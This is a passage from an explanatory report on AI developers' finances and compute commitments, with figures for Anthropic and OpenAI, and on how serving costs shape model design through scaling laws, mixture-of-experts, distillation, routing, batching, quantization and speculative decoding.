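| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 109% |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.95 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's total, from Zitron's report on its audited accounts, may include about $6 billion in shares given to staff, which is not a cash expense. Without those shares, revenue covered 47% of the total. Anthropic's 2025 figures are projections that Epoch AI took from a press report near the end of the year, and they leave out some costs.

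By a rough count, however, customers seem to have paid for about two-thirds of everything Anthropic has done so far. Parekh reports that in the first half of 2026 the company received $110.8 billion from financing and only $3.9 billion from its operations. But at the end of June it still held $131.7 billion, out of $141.1 billion raised in its whole history. It had therefore used a net total of less than $10 billion of investors' money, and was holding the rest mostly to pay for future compute. Customers had paid it about $21 billion since the start of 2023, three-quarters of it in the latest six months.

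Borrowing depends even more on expectations. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of loans for the programme, and lenders agreed to many of them before revenue rose sharply. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are used, has promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't.

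So Anthropic obtained compute worth several times its yearly revenue because others were confident in its future. Deployment still mattered, because lenders rely on payments that customers will eventually have to fund, and investors put in $65 billion after revenue had grown fivefold in five months. Nobody has measured how much a company with equally good models but no customers could have raised. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes how financing costs respond to capabilities among its top requests for data from companies.

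### Trillions for data centres

The companies that build most of the data centres have committed far more than AI developers earn. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count (The Next Web, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). That total includes buildings, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Current spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's annual output, according to Epoch AI.

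Compute has grown accordingly. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Spending on compute has grown faster at the most successful developers, rising about fourfold a year since 2023 at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of the new capacity runs other companies' services, so the trillions are a poor measure of research budgets.

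Anthropic's own commitments came to about $800 billion in its October prospectus and $895.4 billion in the version it filed a week later. Some press reports give lower figures, between $540 billion and $640 billion, partly because they leave out leases on chips. These sums overlap with the $3 trillion, because when Anthropic promises to rent compute from Amazon, Amazon can count on that income to help pay for a data centre. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, and they sell its models to their own customers. The same expected revenue from AI users therefore supports several companies' plans.

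### Do long commitments favour quick income?

A company that owes large payments every month may prefer research that will soon bring in money. Tully counts $630 billion in long-term obligations across seven Anthropic contracts, about 70% of which the company can't cancel. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had promised it only about $10.8 billion of future business. The prospectus states that Anthropic must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

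Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in bills due between October 2026 and September 2027, not counting staff pay. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. If sales stopped growing, Anthropic could raise cash by moving chips from research to serving customers. In GPT-5's four months, OpenAI took in about $1.50 in revenue for each dollar it spent on inference, including inference for free users, whereas research brings in no revenue until a later model is ready.

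Anthropic has some protection against this. Its cash would cover nearly two years of payments at that rate. About $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions that its partners haven't yet met, such as securing financing or getting permits. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) points out that either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

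The commitments can even help research. If demand is lower than expected, a company still has to pay for its spare chips, and running experiments on them costs little more than leaving them idle. This helps only as long as the company can afford the rent. A company with large reserves would probably respond to a brief drop in sales by running more experiments, while one short of cash would probably look for customers, even at very low prices. The contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to favour quick income, but they aren't evidence that it has given up any research to do so.

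### Can compute keep growing fourfold a year?

OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth came partly from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies' share stops rising, spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year to keep up that pace, even after allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

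The large cloud companies are already reaching the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on compute. Anthropic's lenders were willing to wait for years, and the companies behind the chip loan want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment by 2028. This is good evidence that financing will be available for the next year or two, when the sums are tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but much weaker evidence that companies could raise $8 trillion a year. The arrangement also depends on suppliers such as Broadcom being able to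 cover several customers' debts at once.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year, spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, about the historical rate. If no chips wear out, the stock still grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Research would be slower than if spending kept rising, but it would still have more compute every year.

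### What if investment fell?

Investors were already more cautious by November 2026. 吕 reports market talk that OpenAI had lowered its target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of the partners building its computing capacity rely on outside financing, so tighter credit could delay or reduce that capacity or make it more expensive.

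A reader's comment on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* describes a much worse case, in which AI companies run short of cash, investment in infrastructure collapses and financial institutions panic. The links between companies make this more plausible than if each had borrowed alone. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom and Google would have to cover some of the losses and might then have less to spend on other AI projects.

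If new investment stopped, the effect on research would depend on how much of it a company's customers already pay for. With GPT-5's finances, OpenAI would have had almost nothing left for research after its other costs, so it would have had to make deep cuts, stop serving free users or raise prices. At its 2026 revenue, Anthropic could have kept its research at roughly the same level if its customers stayed, but they might not stay in a general downturn, when businesses look for savings.

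If AI companies ran into financial trouble, the chips they had already bought would still be usable. Under the chip loan, Broadcom could take over Anthropic's lease or have the equipment sold, and other laboratories might then rent compute more cheaply. Even if spending on new chips fell by half, the stock of chips in the example above would grow 1.4-fold in the first year instead of 2.6-fold. Research that depends on ever larger training runs would be harmed most, because it needs new data centres, while researchers working on smaller models might find compute easier to get.

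## How does the cost of serving users change which models get built?

A larger model costs more to run for every answer, so a company that expects many users has a reason to build a smaller model and train it for longer. Researchers have worked out roughly how much smaller it should be. Companies have moved in that direction since 2022, though cheaper serving is only one of their reasons.

### The Chinchilla rule

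Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens of text used in training. A company with a fixed amount of training compute can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most extra compute to increase model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) tested this advice with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The researchers found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, which in practice meant about 20 training tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion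 tokens. It took as much training compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger, and did better on a wide range of tasks.

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that a smaller model is also cheaper to run, but they left running costs out of their calculation. The rule suits a research project better than a product, because serving a popular model can take more compute than training it.

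### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, changed the question. They chose how good the model had to be and looked for the cheapest way to train it and serve it. A company should choose N and D to minimise

6ND + 2NT, while keeping L(N, D) = ℓ

where:

- N is the number of parameters
- D is the number of training tokens
- T is the number of tokens the company will serve over the model's lifetime, including both what users send and what the model writes
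- L(N, D) is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text (lower is better)
- ℓ is the loss the company is aiming for

The factor of 2 is the two operations per parameter that a model needs for each token it reads or writes. The loss follows a formula from the Chinchilla work:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

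The original estimates were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected formula agrees with the 20:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

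Suppose a company wants a model as good as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives the 70-billion-parameter model a loss of 1.974, of which 0.0815 comes from its limited size and 0.0752 from its limited data. Halving the size raises the size part to 0.1037. Keeping the total loss the same then requires lowering the data part to 0.0530, which takes about 3.65 trillion training tokens.

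| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens needed | 1.4 trillion | 3.65 trillion | 16.2 trillion |
| Training compute (10²³ operations) | 5.9 | 7.7 | 19.5 |
| Compute to serve 10 trillion tokens (10²³ operations) | 14.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Total (10²³ operations) | 19.9 | 14.7 | 23.5 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30% more compute to train than the original, but 26% less in total if it serves 10 trillion tokens. Its total compute falls below the original's after about 2.5 trillion served tokens. For 10 trillion, 35 billion parameters is close to the size that uses the least compute, and a 20-billion-parameter model would need so much training text that it would use more compute overall than the original. For 100 trillion, the best size would be about 21 billion. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training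 text would be enough to match the original's performance.

Choosing the smaller model gives up a little capability per training run. With the compute that trained the 35-billion-parameter model, the company could have trained one with about 84 billion parameters and a slightly lower loss. But the smaller model saves 5.2 × 10²³ operations overall, almost 90% of the compute needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model. If the company uses that compute for research, building models that take less compute to serve could speed up capability progress. But if lower prices attract more users, serving them may use up the savings.

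The real saving is probably somewhat smaller. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving, but more slowly at the high end than a formula based on ordinary training runs predicts. The 35-billion-parameter model in the example has about 104 tokens per parameter, near the edge of the range that the Chinchilla researchers studied. Before training the model, a company also has to guess how many tokens it will serve. And the calculation assumes full price for text that agents reread, though companies now cache most of it.

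Companies have trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on 8 trillion (about 890). Both are small models meant to be cheap to run, so they are weak evidence about how companies design their largest ones.

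### Models that use only some of their parameters

The calculation changes for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If N_a is the number of parameters used per token, the total compute becomes about 6N_aD + 2N_aT. The loss depends on both N_a and the total number of parameters, so the constants in the example no longer apply, because they come from models that use every parameter for each token.

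This design reduces the conflict between good training and cheap serving. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the same training compute, models with a larger share of inactive parameters reached a lower loss. The best models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, so they also took less computation to serve. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five levels of training compute. A laboratory with no customers would therefore have good reason to choose this design too.

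Abnar and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, those with fewer active parameters did worse at reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less computation per token. The inactive parameters also take up memory. A formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025) implies that if each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of 100 tokens will use about 96% of the experts on average. The chips then have to read almost the whole model from memory, so models with more total parameters still cost more to serve.

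### A larger model or more thinking?

A company can also use extra compute when a customer asks a question, by having the model write out its reasoning before it answers or make several attempts. A model half the size can write twice as much for the same cost.

Roberts and colleagues added repeated attempts to the Chinchilla calculation. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model solves a problem 40% of the time, and a small model that costs a tenth as much per attempt solves it 10% of the time. Ten attempts by the small model cost the same as one by the large model, and at least one of the ten succeeds 65% of the time.

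In their experiments, every model had the same compute for training and the same compute for answering, so a 37-million-parameter model got about 27 attempts per question and a 901-million-parameter model got about one. On a set of simple reasoning questions, the small model succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the large one, which was the best of the models trained by the Chinchilla rule. The best of the small, long-trained models won on all eight tasks. However, a correct attempt only helps a customer if somebody can tell that it is correct, which is often possible with code, because a company can test it, but harder with an essay. All the models also had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

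More thinking doesn't make up for size on every task. A model can work out a proof by thinking for longer, but it usually can't work out an obscure date that it never learned. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 2025) compared GPT-4.5, a very large model that answers without thinking first, with o3-mini, a smaller model that thinks first. GPT-4.5 got 62.5% of short factual questions right and o3-mini got 15%. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini scored 87.3%.

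A company pays for a larger training run once, but it pays for longer thinking with every answer. The more questions it expects, the more it gains from training a model that needs less thinking per answer.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out. OpenAI didn't publish its size, but tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts its compute for pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text) at ten times GPT-4's. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster of chips had enough compute to train the model, so OpenAI had to use several.

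OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to its *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, cost $2 and $8. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not sell the model to developers for long, because it had to balance "supporting current capabilities with building future models." Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers on July 14. A spokesperson gave TechCrunch the same reason, according to *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 for the time being.

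GPT-4.1, the cheaper replacement, scored 54.6% on a test of real programming tasks, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 did better on hard tests of following instructions (54.0% against 49.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (69.5% against 66.3%). Developers who needed those strengths lost access to the better model when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

Each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. The estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total research compute still grew.

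Serving costs may have influenced this choice, but Epoch AI thinks that better returns from reinforcement learning mattered more. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, a saving that would also appeal to a laboratory without customers.

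This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI was short of time, data and compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning requires running a model many times on practice tasks, which takes longer with a larger model. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI had reason not to wait. This was commercial pressure to release a model soon rather than to make it cheap to serve.

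OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Serving customers already took an estimated 44% of its compute. Serving customers may therefore have limited the size of GPT-5 by using chips that a larger training run would have needed, even if OpenAI did not consider the cost of serving GPT-5 itself.

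Epoch AI lists lower serving costs as another likely reason OpenAI didn't make GPT-5 larger, but points out that OpenAI could have trained a larger model and then made a cheaper version of it. The evidence that better returns and a rushed schedule shaped GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that serving costs did. Serving costs are the better-supported explanation for the withdrawal of GPT-4.5, since OpenAI itself mentioned cost and the needs of future models.

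Despite GPT-5's smaller training run, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) counts both it and GPT-4 as major leaps over the previous generation on benchmarks. It attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases, which had already given users part of the improvement.

### Sending easy questions to cheaper models

A company can use different models for different questions. Suppose one question in ten needs a model that costs 20 times as much to run as the basic one. If the company sends only those questions to the expensive model, the average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times the basic cost, about a seventh of the cost of using the expensive model for everything. A company that can do this has less reason to avoid building models that are expensive to run.

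OpenAI launched GPT-5 with an automatic router of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a fast model answered most questions and a reasoning model took the harder ones. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the question required tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data that included when users switched models themselves. Users who reached their usage limits got a smaller version of each model.

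Some users objected to the router, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. But it increased the use of expensive models. Sam Altman said soon after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

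In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money. The Decoder cites a source who said that automatic switching had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. Cost and speed are both reasons to give the mass market a quick model, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

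### Large models as teachers

Distillation gives a company another way to use an expensive model. The company has a large model write answers to many questions, then trains a smaller one to produce similar answers. The smaller model is usually weaker than the large one but better than it would have been without the large model's answers.

Suppose a company has a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active. Serving 10 trillion tokens with it would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Using it instead to generate 100 billion tokens of training data would take 2 × 10²³. Training the 35-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and serving the 10 trillion tokens with that model would take about another 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is about a twelfth of the operations needed to serve the large model directly. This comparison excludes training the large model, which takes the same number of operations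 in both cases.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it had used its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, to help train the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. It released Maverick while Behemoth was still in training. However, a large model isn't necessarily a good teacher. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 without clearly beating the best models from other companies.

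Smaller models can also help to train larger ones. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models. When it withdrew GPT-4.5, it promised to carry the model's creativity and writing quality into later products, but didn't explain how. Because companies can distill large models into smaller ones, the size of a company's products is a poor guide to the size of its largest model. Demand for cheap products could support research on large models if a company expects to distill several products from one large model.

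### The largest models by late 2026

Much larger training runs have come later than the old pattern predicted, but a shortage of chips could explain the delay without any change in what companies wanted to build. A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much compute each year, which You calls unrealistic. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. If its training runs grew at that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about 4.2 years. In 2025, You didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, the size GPT-5 would have needed to follow the pattern, before 2027. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but that forecast is hard to check because OpenAI has kept the training compute of its main models secret since GPT-4.

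Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether companies have held back large models because of serving costs. A company may withhold a model because it is expensive to run, unsafe to release, or more useful for research and distillation, so an unreleased model is not in itself evidence of cost pressure.

Price affects which released models people use, as the shift away from Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's platform showed. ChatGPT's default was still a fast model in May 2026, when OpenAI began giving GPT-5.5 Instant to all users, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). So the most capable models were available to people willing to pay or wait for them, while most people used cheaper models.

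Serving large models has also become easier. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work for agents as a year earlier. Demand for tokens grew even faster, so companies still had to consider the cost of serving large models.

Capabilities have kept improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than one would expect from ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These shares partly reflect how many mathematicians had started using the models, but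 a model has to be capable to make a substantial contribution. None of this evidence shows how fast capabilities would have improved if companies had built larger models instead.

Even a laboratory with no customers would want models that are cheap to run, because reinforcement learning and AI agents that help with research both use a lot of inference. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. Tokens used inside a company also count towards T in the formula, so heavy internal use favours smaller models just as heavy customer use does.

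## How do methods for cutting serving costs work, and do they also help research?

Most methods for cutting serving costs also help research. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts takes about two-thirds to four-fifths of the training time, so halving the cost of each token lets researchers run roughly 50 to 65% more attempts on the same budget. The benefit is smaller when researchers run many versions of a model with only a few requests for each, and some methods make models worse at hard tasks.

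### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, and because the whole prompt is already available, the chips can process all its tokens at once. For each token, they store numbers that will be used again, called the key-value cache. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

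Chips have to fetch a model's parameters from memory before they can calculate with them. When reading a prompt, they fetch each parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. When writing a response, they fetch the parameters again for every new token and do very little arithmetic with each one, so they spend most of the time waiting for memory.

Epoch AI estimated both stages for Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with 8,000 tokens in each prompt and 1,000 in each answer. K2.6 has a trillion parameters of half a byte each, or 500 GB. The rack can read 576,000 GB a second from memory, so it takes 0.87 milliseconds to read all the parameters, which it has to do for each of the 1,000 answer tokens. For each token, it also has to read each request's stored context, which is about 265 MB and takes roughly 0.0005 milliseconds.

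If the rack serves B requests together, the whole job involves:

- 869 + 0.5B milliseconds of reading from memory
- 1.5B milliseconds of arithmetic, two-thirds of it for the prompts

The rack can process the next group's prompts while it generates the current group's answers, so the job takes as long as the slower of the two steps.

| Requests served together | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Tokens written per second |
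|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 150 ms | 109,000 |
| 400 | 1,069 ms | 600 ms | 374,000 |
| 870 | 1,304 ms | 1,305 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 ms | 3,000 ms | 667,000 |

Serving requests together is called batching. Up to about 870 requests, each extra request adds little cost, because the rack has to read the parameters anyway. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and more requests only make everyone wait longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, this happens at about 130 requests, because the amount of arithmetic grows faster than the length of the prompt.

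Real racks are slower than their ratings. When Epoch AI compared its estimates with test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated speed for arithmetic and 30% for memory. But measured costs show the same advantage for large batches. *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a set of benchmark results from the AI chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of a million tokens on GB200 racks at $0.058 with about 1,203 simultaneous requests, $0.334 with about 167, and $0.705 with about 27. The smallest of these batches gives each user about 141 tokens a second, compared with 64 for the largest, but each token costs twelve times as much.

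### Reusing text the model has already read

Agents benefit most from caching context between requests. If an agent works in 40 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, rereading the whole context at every step would mean processing 1.64 million tokens. With caching, the model processes only the 80,000 new tokens, about 5% as many.

Different users can also share stored context if their requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, describes a system that keeps such text on disk in processed form. Caching doesn't affect quality if the stored numbers are exact, but it needs a lot of storage, so companies have a reason to shrink the stored context.

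### Using a few experts for each token

K2.6 needs relatively little arithmetic because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to separate groups called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, so it does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would if it used them all.

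*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) tested models that used between 0.8% and 100% of their parameters for each token. Models using a smaller share did better for the same computation, as Abnar and colleagues also found, and their advantage grew with training compute. However, the largest budget tested was 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly provide a fixed gain, so the advantage may not keep growing at frontier scale.

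The chips have to read nearly all the experts from memory for a large batch, and they also have to send each token to the chips that hold the right experts. DeepSeek wrote software that sends tokens and does the calculations at the same time. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and jobs such as reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast. Those jobs often end with small batches, where delays in sending matter more.

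### Storing less context and searching less of it

In each layer of a model, a mechanism called attention compares the current token with earlier tokens and combines information from those that match best. Ordinary attention stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key for matching and a value with the information to combine. Multi-head latent attention, which K2.6 uses, stores one much shorter list in place of both. Epoch AI estimates that working directly with this compressed list takes three to four times as much attention arithmetic when the model generates text. This is usually worthwhile because the chips have spare computing capacity while they wait for data from memory.

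Even so, K2.6 stores about 31,000 bytes per token. A request with a context of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 4 GB, and reading the context of 125 such requests takes as long as reading the entire model.

DeepSeek has reduced the stored context much further. Its V4 models merge groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, also shares entries between layers and stores most of them at 4 bits per number. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model stores 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash stores, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent tokens. V4.1-Flash also uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, which suits agents because they read far more than they write.

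Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic by using a low-compute scoring step to rank the stored entries, then applying full attention only to the highest-ranked ones. In the second half of V4.1-Flash's layers, the first scoring step searches the whole context and selects a pool of candidates (16,384 in the report's example). Later scoring steps search only this pool and select 512 entries each. As a result, increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter.

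The scoring step can miss something important, such as one line in a long contract that changes the meaning of the rest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no systematic loss of quality in DeepSeek's tests but warns that selection errors could still lower quality in untested cases. It gives the same warning about a shortcut that rebuilds part of the context approximately instead of storing it on disk.

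Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on a test of long documents, and V4-Flash scored 44.7. But V4.1-Flash had nearly twice as many parameters and better training data, which could hide a loss from compression.

### Using fewer bits for each number

Models commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantization rounds each one to fewer bits, often 4. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so each small group of parameters also has a shared scale factor that stretches or shrinks those values to fit the group. At 16 bits per parameter, K2.6 would take up 2,000 GB, and reading it once would take 3.5 milliseconds instead of 0.87.

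Storing parameters in 4 bits saves memory on any chip, but only newer chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports that Nvidia's B200, one of these newer chips, delivers up to 2.95 times as much performance per dollar as the older H200. The B200 is also better in other ways, so the figure overstates what 4-bit arithmetic contributes.

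A company can round the numbers in a finished model, which takes little computation, or include the rounding in training so that the model adapts to it. DeepSeek took the second approach with V4's expert parameters. Training with low precision can be difficult, though. *ReQAT* (2026) proposes a method for matching full-precision reasoning performance using 4-bit numbers, and notes that earlier attempts were unstable or of limited use when parameters, intermediate results and stored context all used 4-bit numbers.

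### Checking several tokens at once

Speculative decoding uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle while a model generates text. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt.

The large model accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability it gives to that token and q is the probability the draft model gives to it. Suppose the draft model proposes "river" 60% of the time in a place where the large model would write it 30% of the time. The large model accepts half of these proposals, so "river" appears 30% of the time. At the first rejection, the large model discards the rest of the draft and supplies a replacement token, chosen so that the other tokens also appear as often as the large model would write them, and the method therefore doesn't reduce quality.

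The average time per token is

(time to draft + time to check) / tokens gained per round

If drafting takes 2 milliseconds, checking takes 10, and each round yields three tokens, the average is 4 milliseconds per token, compared with 10 without a draft model.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of speculative decoding on DeepSeek's live traffic. With the same total output, each user got answers 60–85% faster on V4-Flash and 57–78% faster on V4-Pro than with DeepSeek's previous drafting system. Epoch AI estimates that good speculative decoding increases a rack's total output 1.6 to 2 times, but only while memory is the limit. On a busy system, checking tokens that the model then rejects takes capacity away from other users. DSpark therefore estimates how likely each token is to pass and checks fewer doubtful ones when the system is busy.

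### How cheaper tokens become more experiments

Reinforcement learning benefits directly from cheaper inference. The model writes several attempts at each task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed each of these steps while training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*. The second column below shows what would happen if writing tokens took half as long.

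| Stage of one training round | Measured time | Time with writing at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attempts | 133.6 s | 66.8 s |
| Recalculating each token's probability | 17.9 s | 17.9 s |
| Updating the model | 31.4 s | 31.4 s |
| Preparation and data | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Total | 185.3 s | 118.5 s |

The same chips could then complete 1.56 times as many rounds in the same time, so a budget that paid for 500,000 attempts would now pay for about 780,000. In general, if writing takes up a share *R* of the training time and becomes *a* times as fast, training becomes 1/(*R*/*a* + 1 − *R*) times as fast. Because the other stages would take as long as before, this training would be only 3.6 times as fast even if writing took no time.

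Generating text takes up an even larger share in some systems. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts it at 75–80% of post-training time. At 80%, halving the generation time would make post-training 1.67 times as fast.

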